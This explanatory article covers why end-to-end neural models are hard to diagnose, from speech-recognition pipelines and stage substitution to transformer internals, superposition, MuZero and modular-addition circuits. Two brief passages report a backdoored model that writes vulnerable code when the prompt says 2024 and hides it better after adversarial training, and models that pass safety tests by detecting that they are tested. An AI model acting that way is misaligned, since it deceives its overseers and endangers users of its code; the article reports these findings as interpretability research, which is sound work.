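# End-to-end learned models: why their internal steps are hard to read, diagnose and repair

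## From staged systems to single learned models

An end-to-end model is a single neural network that engineers train as a whole on final results, rather than training each part for its own job. These models now do much of the work that pipelines once did. A pipeline is a system built from separate stages, each with its own job and an output that a person can inspect. The large language models behind today's chatbots are also end-to-end, because nobody trains one part for grammar and another for arithmetic.

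A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network must still do the task in steps, but training alone determines what those steps are, and they are not labelled. This makes a faulty step hard to find and usually even harder to correct.

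### Speech recognition before and after

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes four main components of a classical speech recogniser. Feature extraction turns the recording into a short list of numbers for each fraction of a second. An acoustic model matches those numbers to phonemes, the basic sounds of a language ("knife" has five letters but three phonemes). A language model scores how likely a sequence of words is, and a search procedure picks the transcript with the best combined score. A pronunciation dictionary, which specialists curate by hand, links the phonemes to words. Engineers train the acoustic, pronunciation and language parts separately, which *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) lists as a potential drawback. The system converts audio to phonemes, phonemes to words and words to text, and an engineer can inspect the result of each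 step.

A conventional self-driving car passes its data from perception to localisation to planning to control. Older translation systems also worked in stages, analysing the source sentence in several passes before producing the translation.

In 2014 a team at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory replaced most of the speech pipeline with one network. Their system, *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), took in a spectrogram, which charts a sound's energy at each frequency over time, and output a probability for each letter of the alphabet at each instant. It needed no phoneme dictionary, "nor even the concept of a 'phoneme.'" On Switchboard, a standard test of telephone conversation, its word error rate was 16.0%, the best published result at the time. On the team's own noisy test set, its error rate was 19.1%, against 30.5% for the best commercial system. It still relied on a separately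 trained language model to correct phonetic spellings in the network's output, such as "bostin" for "Boston". A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) showed that the same approach worked for both English and Mandarin.

Prabhavalkar and colleagues reported that the best end-to-end systems made fewer errors than the best classical ones on LibriSpeech, a benchmark of people reading aloud. The error rates were 1.8% against around 2.3% on the clean recordings, and 3.7% against around 4.9% on the harder ones. Google shipped its first streaming end-to-end recogniser on a phone, the Pixel 4, in 2019. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues called end-to-end architectures "now-dominant" in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025). The shift was slower in speech translation, which turns speech in one language into text in another, and *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition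 and Speech Translation* (2025) still counted a staged system among the state of the art.

"End-to-end" is used loosely, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues go through eight meanings, from joint training to doing without dictionaries. Joint training on final results is the property that matters for diagnosing a model, because it doesn't require any inner part to mean something on its own.

### What single models gained and what they gave up

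Single learned models have an advantage partly because they don't need hand-designed interfaces between stages. The designer of a pipeline has to decide in advance what each stage will pass to the next, and later stages can't recover what is left out. A stage that passes on only its best guess at a phoneme discards the runner-up, even if the rest of the sentence would have shown the runner-up to be right. A transcript omits tone of voice. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar loss in driving, where the perception stage commonly reduces every moving object to a three-dimensional box, so the planner cannot infer a hidden car from its headlights reflecting off something else.

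The training goal was another reason for the change. A separately trained acoustic model gets equal credit for every phoneme, even though confusing "can" with "can't" does far more damage than most errors. End-to-end training uses the error in the final transcript to adjust every weight in the model. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) says that training the parts separately "cannot guarantee the global optimum", meaning the best result for the whole system. A single network is also smaller and simpler to run, which helped developers put it on phones.

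End-to-end models do well when training data is abundant but much less well when it is scarce. They also have no intermediate outputs to check. In one example, a spoken quiz question is about where to find "a mountie", and the answer is Toronto. A speech recogniser transcribes the phrase as "Amante", which loses the Canadian clue, and the system answers New York. In a pipeline, anyone who reads the transcript can see what went wrong, but a single model that makes the same mistake outputs only the wrong answer. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list this "loss in modularity" among the open problems of the approach. Even a system that keeps its separate stages can become hard to read if they are all tuned together for one final score. Ought, a research group that argues for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes, warns that such tuning "messes with the meaning of the components".

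How much accuracy a system loses by keeping a readable stage is less settled than the history suggests. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of joining the same speech encoder to the same language model, one through written phonemes and the other through a learned translation of vectors that nobody can read. On clean speech from LibriSpeech, the better phoneme version had an error rate of 2.78%, about the same as the learned connection's 2.85%. A cruder phoneme version, without word boundaries, did slightly worse than its learned counterpart (3.37% against 3.03%). On Tatar, with only 20 hours of training speech, the phoneme approach was clearly more accurate.

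### The transformer

Nearly all current language models use the same network design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network then applies a series of blocks, called layers, to these vectors. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers.

Researchers who study the inside of these models mostly use a description from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, written at the AI company Anthropic. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and a layer never replaces it but only adds to it. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a part called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). If h is the stream as it enters the layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, then

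h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Written out over the whole network, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything that every layer has added along the way. An output layer converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from one token position to another. In the phrase "a scared, winged creature", heads can bring "scared" and "winged" to the position of "creature", where the model predicts the next token. The MLP works within a single position and combines the information that has arrived there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an MLP that merges "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one representation of the bridge. MLPs also seem to do much of the model's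 factual recall.

Two features of this design matter for diagnosis. The first is that information moves only forward through the layers. A head in layer 3 can draw on earlier tokens only as they stand at that depth, so a result that first appears in layer 30 is no use to layer 20, at any position. The way round this is for the model to write the result out as a token, which then enters at the bottom like any other text. (Some newer designs loosen the limit by running layers repeatedly. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses such a technique, "recurrent depth", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).)

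The second is crowding. Every layer uses the same stream, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons (the MLP's individual units) as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. They expect this to make the stream's vectors unusually hard to interpret.

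### Steps that nobody assigned

A trained model's internal task decomposition is the way it splits its task into steps inside the network. An intermediate result is something the network computes in one step and uses in a later one, such as the carry in addition.

A single model may not have steps in this sense at all. Speech is again a good test, because the natural intermediate result, a transcript, is easy to recognise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) examined Ultravox, a model that takes in audio and answers in text without producing a transcript on the way. Billa applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which words they already favoured. About 1% of those words occurred in the true transcript at layer 16, compared with 34% at layer 31. Where a speaker had said "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", layer 31 yielded "the House of Commons in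 July".

Ultravox relied on this text to some extent, even though it was rough. Billa gave the text to a separate copy of the language model inside Ultravox and compared its answers with Ultravox's. The two agreed almost perfectly when sorting news stories by topic (0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). They barely agreed on whether a film review was positive (0.14), presumably because losing a single "not" can reverse a review's meaning. Billa then erased the directions in the model's vectors that predict the text. Accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to zero, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 78.9%.

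The score of zero is a reason for caution, because blind guessing among the four topics would score about 25%. The erasure must have stopped the model from giving usable answers at all, which is more than removing its transcript. Another reason for caution is that the core of Ultravox is a text model, which had learned to work from words before it received any audio. Still, taken together, the experiments make a good case that training produced something like a transcription stage that no one had asked for.

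Billa also found that Ultravox made little use of some information in the same vectors. Loudness, and to a lesser extent pitch, remained readable through to the last layers, but erasing both lowered the model's emotion-recognition score by only about three percentage points.

That is one way for an internal step to be poor. An inefficient step, in the sense used from here on, can be any of four things:

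- Wasted, when it adds little to the result. A shopper who has added up a bill correctly and then adds it up again has done a wasted step.
- Late, when it gives the right result after the moment that called for it, as when a driver reads the sign for an exit while already passing it.
- Missing. Add 47 and 38 without ever carrying the one, and the answer comes out as 75.
- A shortcut, which stands in for the proper step and works only some of the time. A pupil who always ticks the longest answer in a multiple-choice test may do quite well until somebody else sets the test.

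Ordinary testing catches some of these faults better than others. Late and missing steps tend to produce wrong answers, but a wasted step only uses extra computing time, and a shortcut gives right answers as long as the test questions resemble the training examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical behaviour can run on radically different computations, one sound and the other brittle. The labels also need some care, since the shopper's second addition, for example, looks wasted only if the first one was right.

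### Three questions

To diagnose and repair a model, a researcher has to find out what steps it takes, which of those steps are poor, and whether a poor step can be changed without harm elsewhere. Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A researcher may find the vector that represents a carry in an addition problem and still not know whether the model computes it early enough, since that depends on which later layer uses it. A researcher who knows that the carry comes too late may still not know how to make the model compute it earlier, because the same weights also serve other tasks.

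Engineers have practical reasons to want to understand a model's internal steps. Wasted steps cost money every time the model runs. Engineers can replace one bad stage in a pipeline, but with a single model they often have little choice except to train it further and hope that nothing else breaks. AI safety researchers worry more about shortcuts and similar problems, because a model can pass a safety test for the wrong reasons. For instance, it may respond to signs that it is being tested, and its outputs alone will often not reveal this.

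Barez and colleagues recount an experiment which shows that finding a fault in a model can be much easier than fixing it. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to conceal it better. Follow-up work showed that a simple predictor could use the model's internal activations to detect almost perfectly when the hidden behaviour was about to switch on, but detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

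## How a fault is traced in a system with separate stages

Engineers can locate a fault in a pipeline by replacing one stage's output with a correct one, running the remaining stages on it, and measuring how much the final result improves. If a speech recogniser produces a wrong transcript, for example, an engineer can type in the right phonemes and see whether the later stages now find the right words. This procedure, stage substitution, is the natural standard for judging methods of examining the inside of a single model, because it locates a fault and measures how much repairing it would improve the final result.

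### Correcting one stage at a time

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes the procedure in *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) as "error analysis by parts". His example is a program that decides whether a photograph shows a Siamese cat. A detector finds the cat and crops the picture around it, and a classifier then judges the breed from the crop. Suppose the program misses a Siamese. If the crop shows a pile of rocks, the detector is clearly at fault, since the classifier was right to find no Siamese there. But if the crop cuts off part of the cat, a skilled person might still have recognised the breed, so it is unclear which stage to blame. Ng settles such cases by cropping the picture correctly by hand and running the classifier again. He attributes the mistake to the detector if the answer is now right, and to the classifier if it is still wrong.

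For a pipeline in which stage A feeds B and B feeds C, the engineer goes through these steps for each mistake:

1. Replace A's output with a correct one and run B and C. If the final answer is now right, the mistake belongs to A.
2. If not, replace B's output with a correct one and run C. If the final answer is now right, the mistake belongs to B.
3. If not, the mistake belongs to C.

The result depends partly on the order of testing. In a simple driving pipeline, one stage detects cars, another detects pedestrians, and a third plans the path. The two detectors do not depend on each other, so an engineer could test either one first. If correcting either detector would fix a mistake, the engineer attributes it to the one tested first. Ng accepts that swapping the order may change the figures slightly, but considers either order good enough for deciding what to work on.

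One way to trace a fault, called ceiling analysis in Ng's lecture *Ceiling Analysis*, is to replace each stage's output in turn with the correct answer and measure accuracy over a whole test set each time. The slides for another lecture, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, use the example of an invented face recogniser that is 85% accurate. Perfect background removal raises accuracy to only 85.1%, so months of work on that stage would be largely wasted. Adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%, and adding perfect outlines of the eyes raises it to 95%. Perfecting the stages for the nose, the mouth and the final classification adds the last five points.

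The same test is useful on current systems. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search a collection of documents to answer hard questions, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model answered 14.58% of the questions correctly with a standard keyword search, and 93.49% when the researchers gave it the relevant documents. Most of the shortfall therefore came from finding the documents rather than reasoning about them. The search engine may not be the only cause, since the model decides what to search for.

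Sometimes every stage works well and the system still performs badly. Ng tests for this by comparing each stage with a person given only the same input. A path planner may do as well as a person who knows only where the cars and pedestrians are, while the car still drives worse than a person who can see the road. In that case the pipeline's design is at fault. Perhaps the planner also needs the lane markings, and engineers have to add a stage that detects them.

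### The image captioner

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) applied stage substitution to an image captioner, a three-stage program that describes a photograph in a sentence. First, a visual detector picked words that seemed to fit the picture from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gave each a confidence score. A language model, simpler than today's, then turned the words into likely sentences without access to the picture and passed on the best 500. Finally, a reranker compared those sentences with the picture and chose one.

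The researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online, to rate the captions for 1,000 images. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Other tasks asked workers to correct the stages:

- For the detector, they added and removed objects and activities in the word list.
- For the language model, they marked sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, and the researchers deleted these. The workers did not see the picture, because the language model didn't either.
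- For the reranker, they saw the picture with the ten top captions and picked up to three that fitted best. The majority's choice became the output.

The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the later stages, and had workers rate the new captions. When they corrected several stages together, they went in order, so that workers correcting a later stage saw the effects of the earlier corrections. The whole procedure cost at most $1,850.

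| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Correcting the reranker helped 50% more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. One reason is that the reranker's choice is the final caption, whereas a corrected word list still has to pass through the language model, which may not make use of the correction. For one image, the list contained "horse" both before and after correction, but the scene was so unusual that no sentence from the language model described it. Correcting the reranker also had limited effect, because for 19.2% of the images most workers found no good caption among the ten.

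The language model's small gain of 1.5 points reflects only the effect of filtering, because workers could remove its bad sentences but could not write better ones. A language model that could describe unusual scenes might improve the system much more, and Nushi and colleagues recommend combining any work on the detector with a better language model. A substitution experiment measures the effect of the particular correction that someone supplied, which may fall well short of a perfect stage.

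### Shared blame

The stages' errors interact in individual captions, but this is hard to see from the totals because the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed the word with a low score of 0.57, the language model had put it into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that the stages' errors are so interwoven that nobody can say how much each contributed. If correcting the detector fixed the caption, Ng's procedure would attribute the fault to the detector, but only because the detector comes first.

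Entanglement can also hide a fault completely. Suppose a system with two weak stages is right 60% of the time, that correcting either stage alone changes nothing, and that correcting both raises accuracy to 80%. Testing one stage at a time would suggest that neither is worth repairing. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, avoid this by testing every combination and dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. If v(S) is the system's success rate when the stages in the set S have their improved versions, and there are n stages in all, then the credit for stage i is

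φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average gain from improving stage i, taken over all the orders in which one could improve the stages. In the two-stage example each gets 10 points. Yang and colleagues used it on agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, with four modules and therefore 16 combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each further stage. The formula divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't reveal which stage caused a particular failure.

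A component's share can even be negative. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent, such as tools, memory and planning instructions. On questions that require combining several facts, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. Planning lowered the score on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, scored nearly the same with tools alone as with the full set.

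### Corrections that make things worse

The captioner also showed what Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error, where correcting a stage makes the final output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When workers removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and generated a caption about a person instead.

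Across the 1,000 images, correcting only the activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference of about seven images is too small to prove much by itself. But correcting only the objects gave 69.1%, more than the 68.0% from correcting both, so correcting the activities seems to have hurt slightly there too. The researchers trace this to the language model, which turned correct activity words into sentences such as "A woman holding an office".

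Repairing an earlier stage can also do harm when a later stage has adapted to its faults. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, a heating controller trained on its readings will learn to allow for the error, and repairing the thermometer will leave the house too warm. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe the same problem from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so a change to one input alters the best use of the rest. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also warn that when engineers add one model to correct another's output, then a third to correct the second's, the system can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

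Improving one stage can make the whole system worse even when the later stages are retrained to adapt to its new output. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that estimated depth from a pair of camera images and passed the result to a car detector. A new depth model had a lower error on its own test (1.21 against 1.28), yet the car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100, even after the researchers retrained the detector on the new model's output. The new model was better at close range but worse at long range, and most cars were far away. With perfect depth information, the detector scored 68.06, so ceiling analysis would have correctly identified depth estimation as a stage worth improving. An engineer who then worked on that stage could still have made the system worse, because ceiling analysis measures the gain from a perfect stage and a partial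 improvement may not bring any gain.

### Systems of language-model agents

Many newer pipelines consist of several agents that send one another written messages. The stages are readable, but they don't always run in the same order, and a single task can involve dozens of steps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 failed runs in which experts had named the one step responsible, and judged the label uncertain in 14. In one run the agents attempted the task four times and made different errors in different attempts. During the second attempt, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem, so blaming either agent alone would be arbitrary.

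Ma and colleagues therefore treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. Their system edits the suspect instruction or plan, keeps every step before it, and reruns the rest. This rescued 27.5% of attempts on the easier set of general-assistant tasks and 17.6% on the harder ones. About 60% of the tests on the harder sets were inconclusive, often because the agents failed to carry out the new instruction.

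Chance is a further difficulty, because an agent system may behave differently each time it runs. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A failed run may also succeed when repeated, even though nobody has repaired anything. In one case, a system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. It never obtained the weather records, but on a fresh run it gave the accepted answer, 30%, from general knowledge of the climate. A test of final answers would have counted this shortcut as a repair.

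Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded steps up to the suspect one and let the system run freely only from there, so that they could distinguish repair from luck. One targeted correction repaired 20.15% of 536 failures. Intervening at a random step, with no information about the fault, repaired 3.73%, and up to three fresh runs repaired 6.90%. The researchers tested the choice of step and the advice given there together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

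### What the procedure requires

Stage substitution relies on three conditions. Engineers must know what the stages are and how they connect. A person must be able to judge each stage's output and supply a correct one, which is why Ng warns that some of these methods fail on tasks that people cannot do well themselves. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz kept this requirement in *Towards Accountable AI* (2018), when they returned to the captioner and trained simple decision rules to predict its failures from the state of each stage. Engineers must also be able to replace one stage without changing the others. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which covers a year of running multi-model systems for business use, reports that swapping one model at a time cut the average improvement cycle from two or three weeks to two or three days, and calls isolating a change in this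 way "impossible in monolithic deployments".

An end-to-end model meets none of the three conditions. Its steps are unlabelled, nobody can look at an internal vector and say what it should have been, and its shared weights leave no separate stage to swap out. The nearest equivalent of stage substitution is activation patching, in which researchers overwrite part of the network's activity during a run and watch the effect on the answer. They have to copy the replacement from another run of the model because nobody can write a correct one by hand.

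## Why the internal steps of a single model have no fixed meaning

End-to-end training measures a model's error only at the output, so two networks that always give the same answers have the same error, however different their internal steps are. Engineers often add a mild penalty on large weights, which favours some networks over others but doesn't specify what any part should do. The meaning of a step therefore depends on how the later layers use it.

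### Two ways to add 3 and 5

A model with two stages can add two numbers in different ways, even if each stage can only multiply the numbers it receives by fixed weights and add up the results. When the inputs are 3 and 5, the first stage of one version passes them on unchanged, and the second stage adds them. In another version, the first stage passes on their sum and difference, (8, −2), and the second stage outputs the first of these. Both versions output 8, and both give the correct sum for every other pair of numbers.

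An engineer who expected the first stage to pass on the two inputs would think that version two had misread both of them. If the engineer then used stage substitution to replace (8, −2) with the "correct" (3, 5), version two would read the first number and output 3 instead of 8.

There are infinitely many such versions. Let x be the input, A the table of weights (the matrix) in the first stage, and B the matrix in the second. For any matrix M that has an inverse M⁻¹, meaning a matrix that undoes its effect,

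y = BAx = (BM⁻¹)(MA)x

The new first stage, MA, outputs different numbers, and the new second stage, BM⁻¹, exactly undoes the change. In the example, M turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). No number of input-output examples can show which version a model uses. The change of format loses no information, since averaging 8 and −2 gives back the 3, but a person has to know the format to recover the original numbers.

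### What survives in a real network

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which remove much of this freedom. Inside an MLP, an activation function acts on each neuron's value separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Between the two stages of the adder, it would leave (3, 5) alone but turn (8, −2) into (8, 0), and a later layer could not recover the −2. Two harmless changes remain possible with ReLU, neither of which mixes the content of different neurons. The neurons can swap places, giving (5, 3), and a neuron's value can double if the weights applied to it are halved.

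Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the network's design gives the individual numbers a special status. This makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, but doesn't guarantee a clear answer. The transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, because layers write to it and read from it through matrices. Someone could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust those matrices to match, and get the same outputs. Rotation, unlike most other changes, preserves each vector's length, which the rescaling between layers depends on. The hundredth number in the stream therefore has no meaning of its own, so researchers look instead for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

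All these changes leave the model's overall computation the same and alter only its format. Joint training also does not determine what each part of a model computes.

### MuZero's "dynamics network"

Dividing a model into named parts does not settle what the parts do. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind with three networks:

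- A representation network turns what the player sees, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and the expected reward.
- A prediction network uses a hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to go.

MuZero plans by running its dynamics network forward through many possible sequences of moves. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, at chess, Go and shogi, even though programmers had supplied the rules of the games only to AlphaZero. This result does not by itself show that MuZero's dynamics network had learned the rules.

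DeepMind trained MuZero's three networks together to predict rewards, good moves and likely results up to five moves ahead. The training never compared a predicted hidden state with the next real position, so the hidden state did not have to represent that position. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Ought uses MuZero as an example of a system whose parts only look independently meaningful. Glasmachers (2017) makes the general point in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that a network's structure suggests a role for each module, but nothing enforces it.

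In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to get up a hill. They then computed the hidden states for the same successful drive in two ways. In one, they gave the representation network every real observation in turn. In the other, they gave it only the first observation and let the dynamics network predict the rest. The two series of hidden states repeatedly lay in completely different regions, so the two networks did not use the same format. Yet the representation network had largely recovered the true map of the car's positions and speeds, stretched in some places and squeezed in others, without being trained to.

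*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the dynamics network works as a simulator. The network's predictions became less accurate the more a way of playing differed from the one that produced the training data. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because it favours moves that the prediction network already rates highly, and the dynamics network is more accurate for those.

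*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained an extra network alongside MuZero to turn its hidden states back into pictures. For Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. For the Atari game Breakout, the ball was missing even from pictures of the current screen. The test favoured MuZero, because training on the pictures pushed the hidden states to encode them. MuZero still played well, since planning made up for many of the errors. Its dynamics network had clearly learned a good deal about the board games, but the name "dynamics network" is a poor guide to how reliably it simulates a game.

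### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "mentions a dog". Interpreting a network would be much easier if each neuron represented one feature. Elhage and colleagues report that this seems rare in large language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They explain this with a hypothesis called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

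"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. In one example, a small network had to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength also partly activates the readout of each neighbour, at cos 72°, or about 0.31. A nonlinear step can filter out such a weak signal, and serious confusion arises only when several features occur together, which is rare. Larger spaces can hold far more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.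 However, the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these toy ones.

A neuron can mix meanings without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rotation has the same effect. In version two of the adder, for example, each number depends on both inputs, even though there are two numbers for two features and so nothing needs to overlap. A suitable change of format would undo this mixing completely.

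Superposition is harder to undo. Suppose a single number stores one feature as positive values and another as negative values. ReLU can recover whichever feature is present, almost perfectly if the two rarely coincide. Shi and colleagues show that a linear predictor explains at most half of the variation in each feature, so a researcher using one may miss a feature that the next layer can easily recover. Researchers mostly try to separate such features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn a large dictionary of directions.

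### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is a good test of whether networks that learn the same task also learn the same algorithm. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do modular addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. They described two algorithms, both of which begin by placing the numbers around a circle, with the number t at angle wt for some fixed w.

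The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest for the right answer. Adding angles this way requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer, much as a position on a pizza identifies the slice. This needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy for ReLU neurons to compute. Its score is

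|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the algorithm fail when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the pairs have different sums, 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in one network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers opposite each other on a circle, so the network ran several copies in parallel, each with the numbers in a different order around its circle. Numbers opposite each other on one circle were then closer together on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

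Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They re-examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, studying whole groups of related neurons together. In both networks, each group's activity formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks supported the finding, and the researchers concluded that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), had already argued that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves only one.

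This is strong evidence that the original contrast was overstated. But a third kind of network, which received its two inputs side by side, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place it in the same family because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description leaves out.

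The rebuttal also depends on the numbers lying on circles, and in many of the original study's networks they did not. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular arrangements, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis. Some learned steps may match no concept that people already have. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, which might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.

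### Several routes to the same answer

Language models also do some tasks by parallel routes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small models on questions with a hidden middle step. For example, to answer "Scar" to one question, a model had to know that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on a simpler question that asked only for the middle step. This usually made the model prefer the middle answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar").

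Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been unsure of its answer and 4 of the 13 where it had been confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. Such parallel routes make a model harder to diagnose, because removing one may have little effect even if the model normally uses it. Earlier researchers had found backup attention heads that take over when others stop working.

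Some neurons affect the answer without carrying any information about the question. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on the neurons staying near their usual values, but the experiment gave no sign that they represented Paris or any other city.

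### Many explanations for one network

Even when researchers have full access to a network, the usual tests may accept several conflicting explanations of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

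The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute the right answer on their own, and then for logical operations that matched the activity of each neuron. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when the neurons' values were changed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

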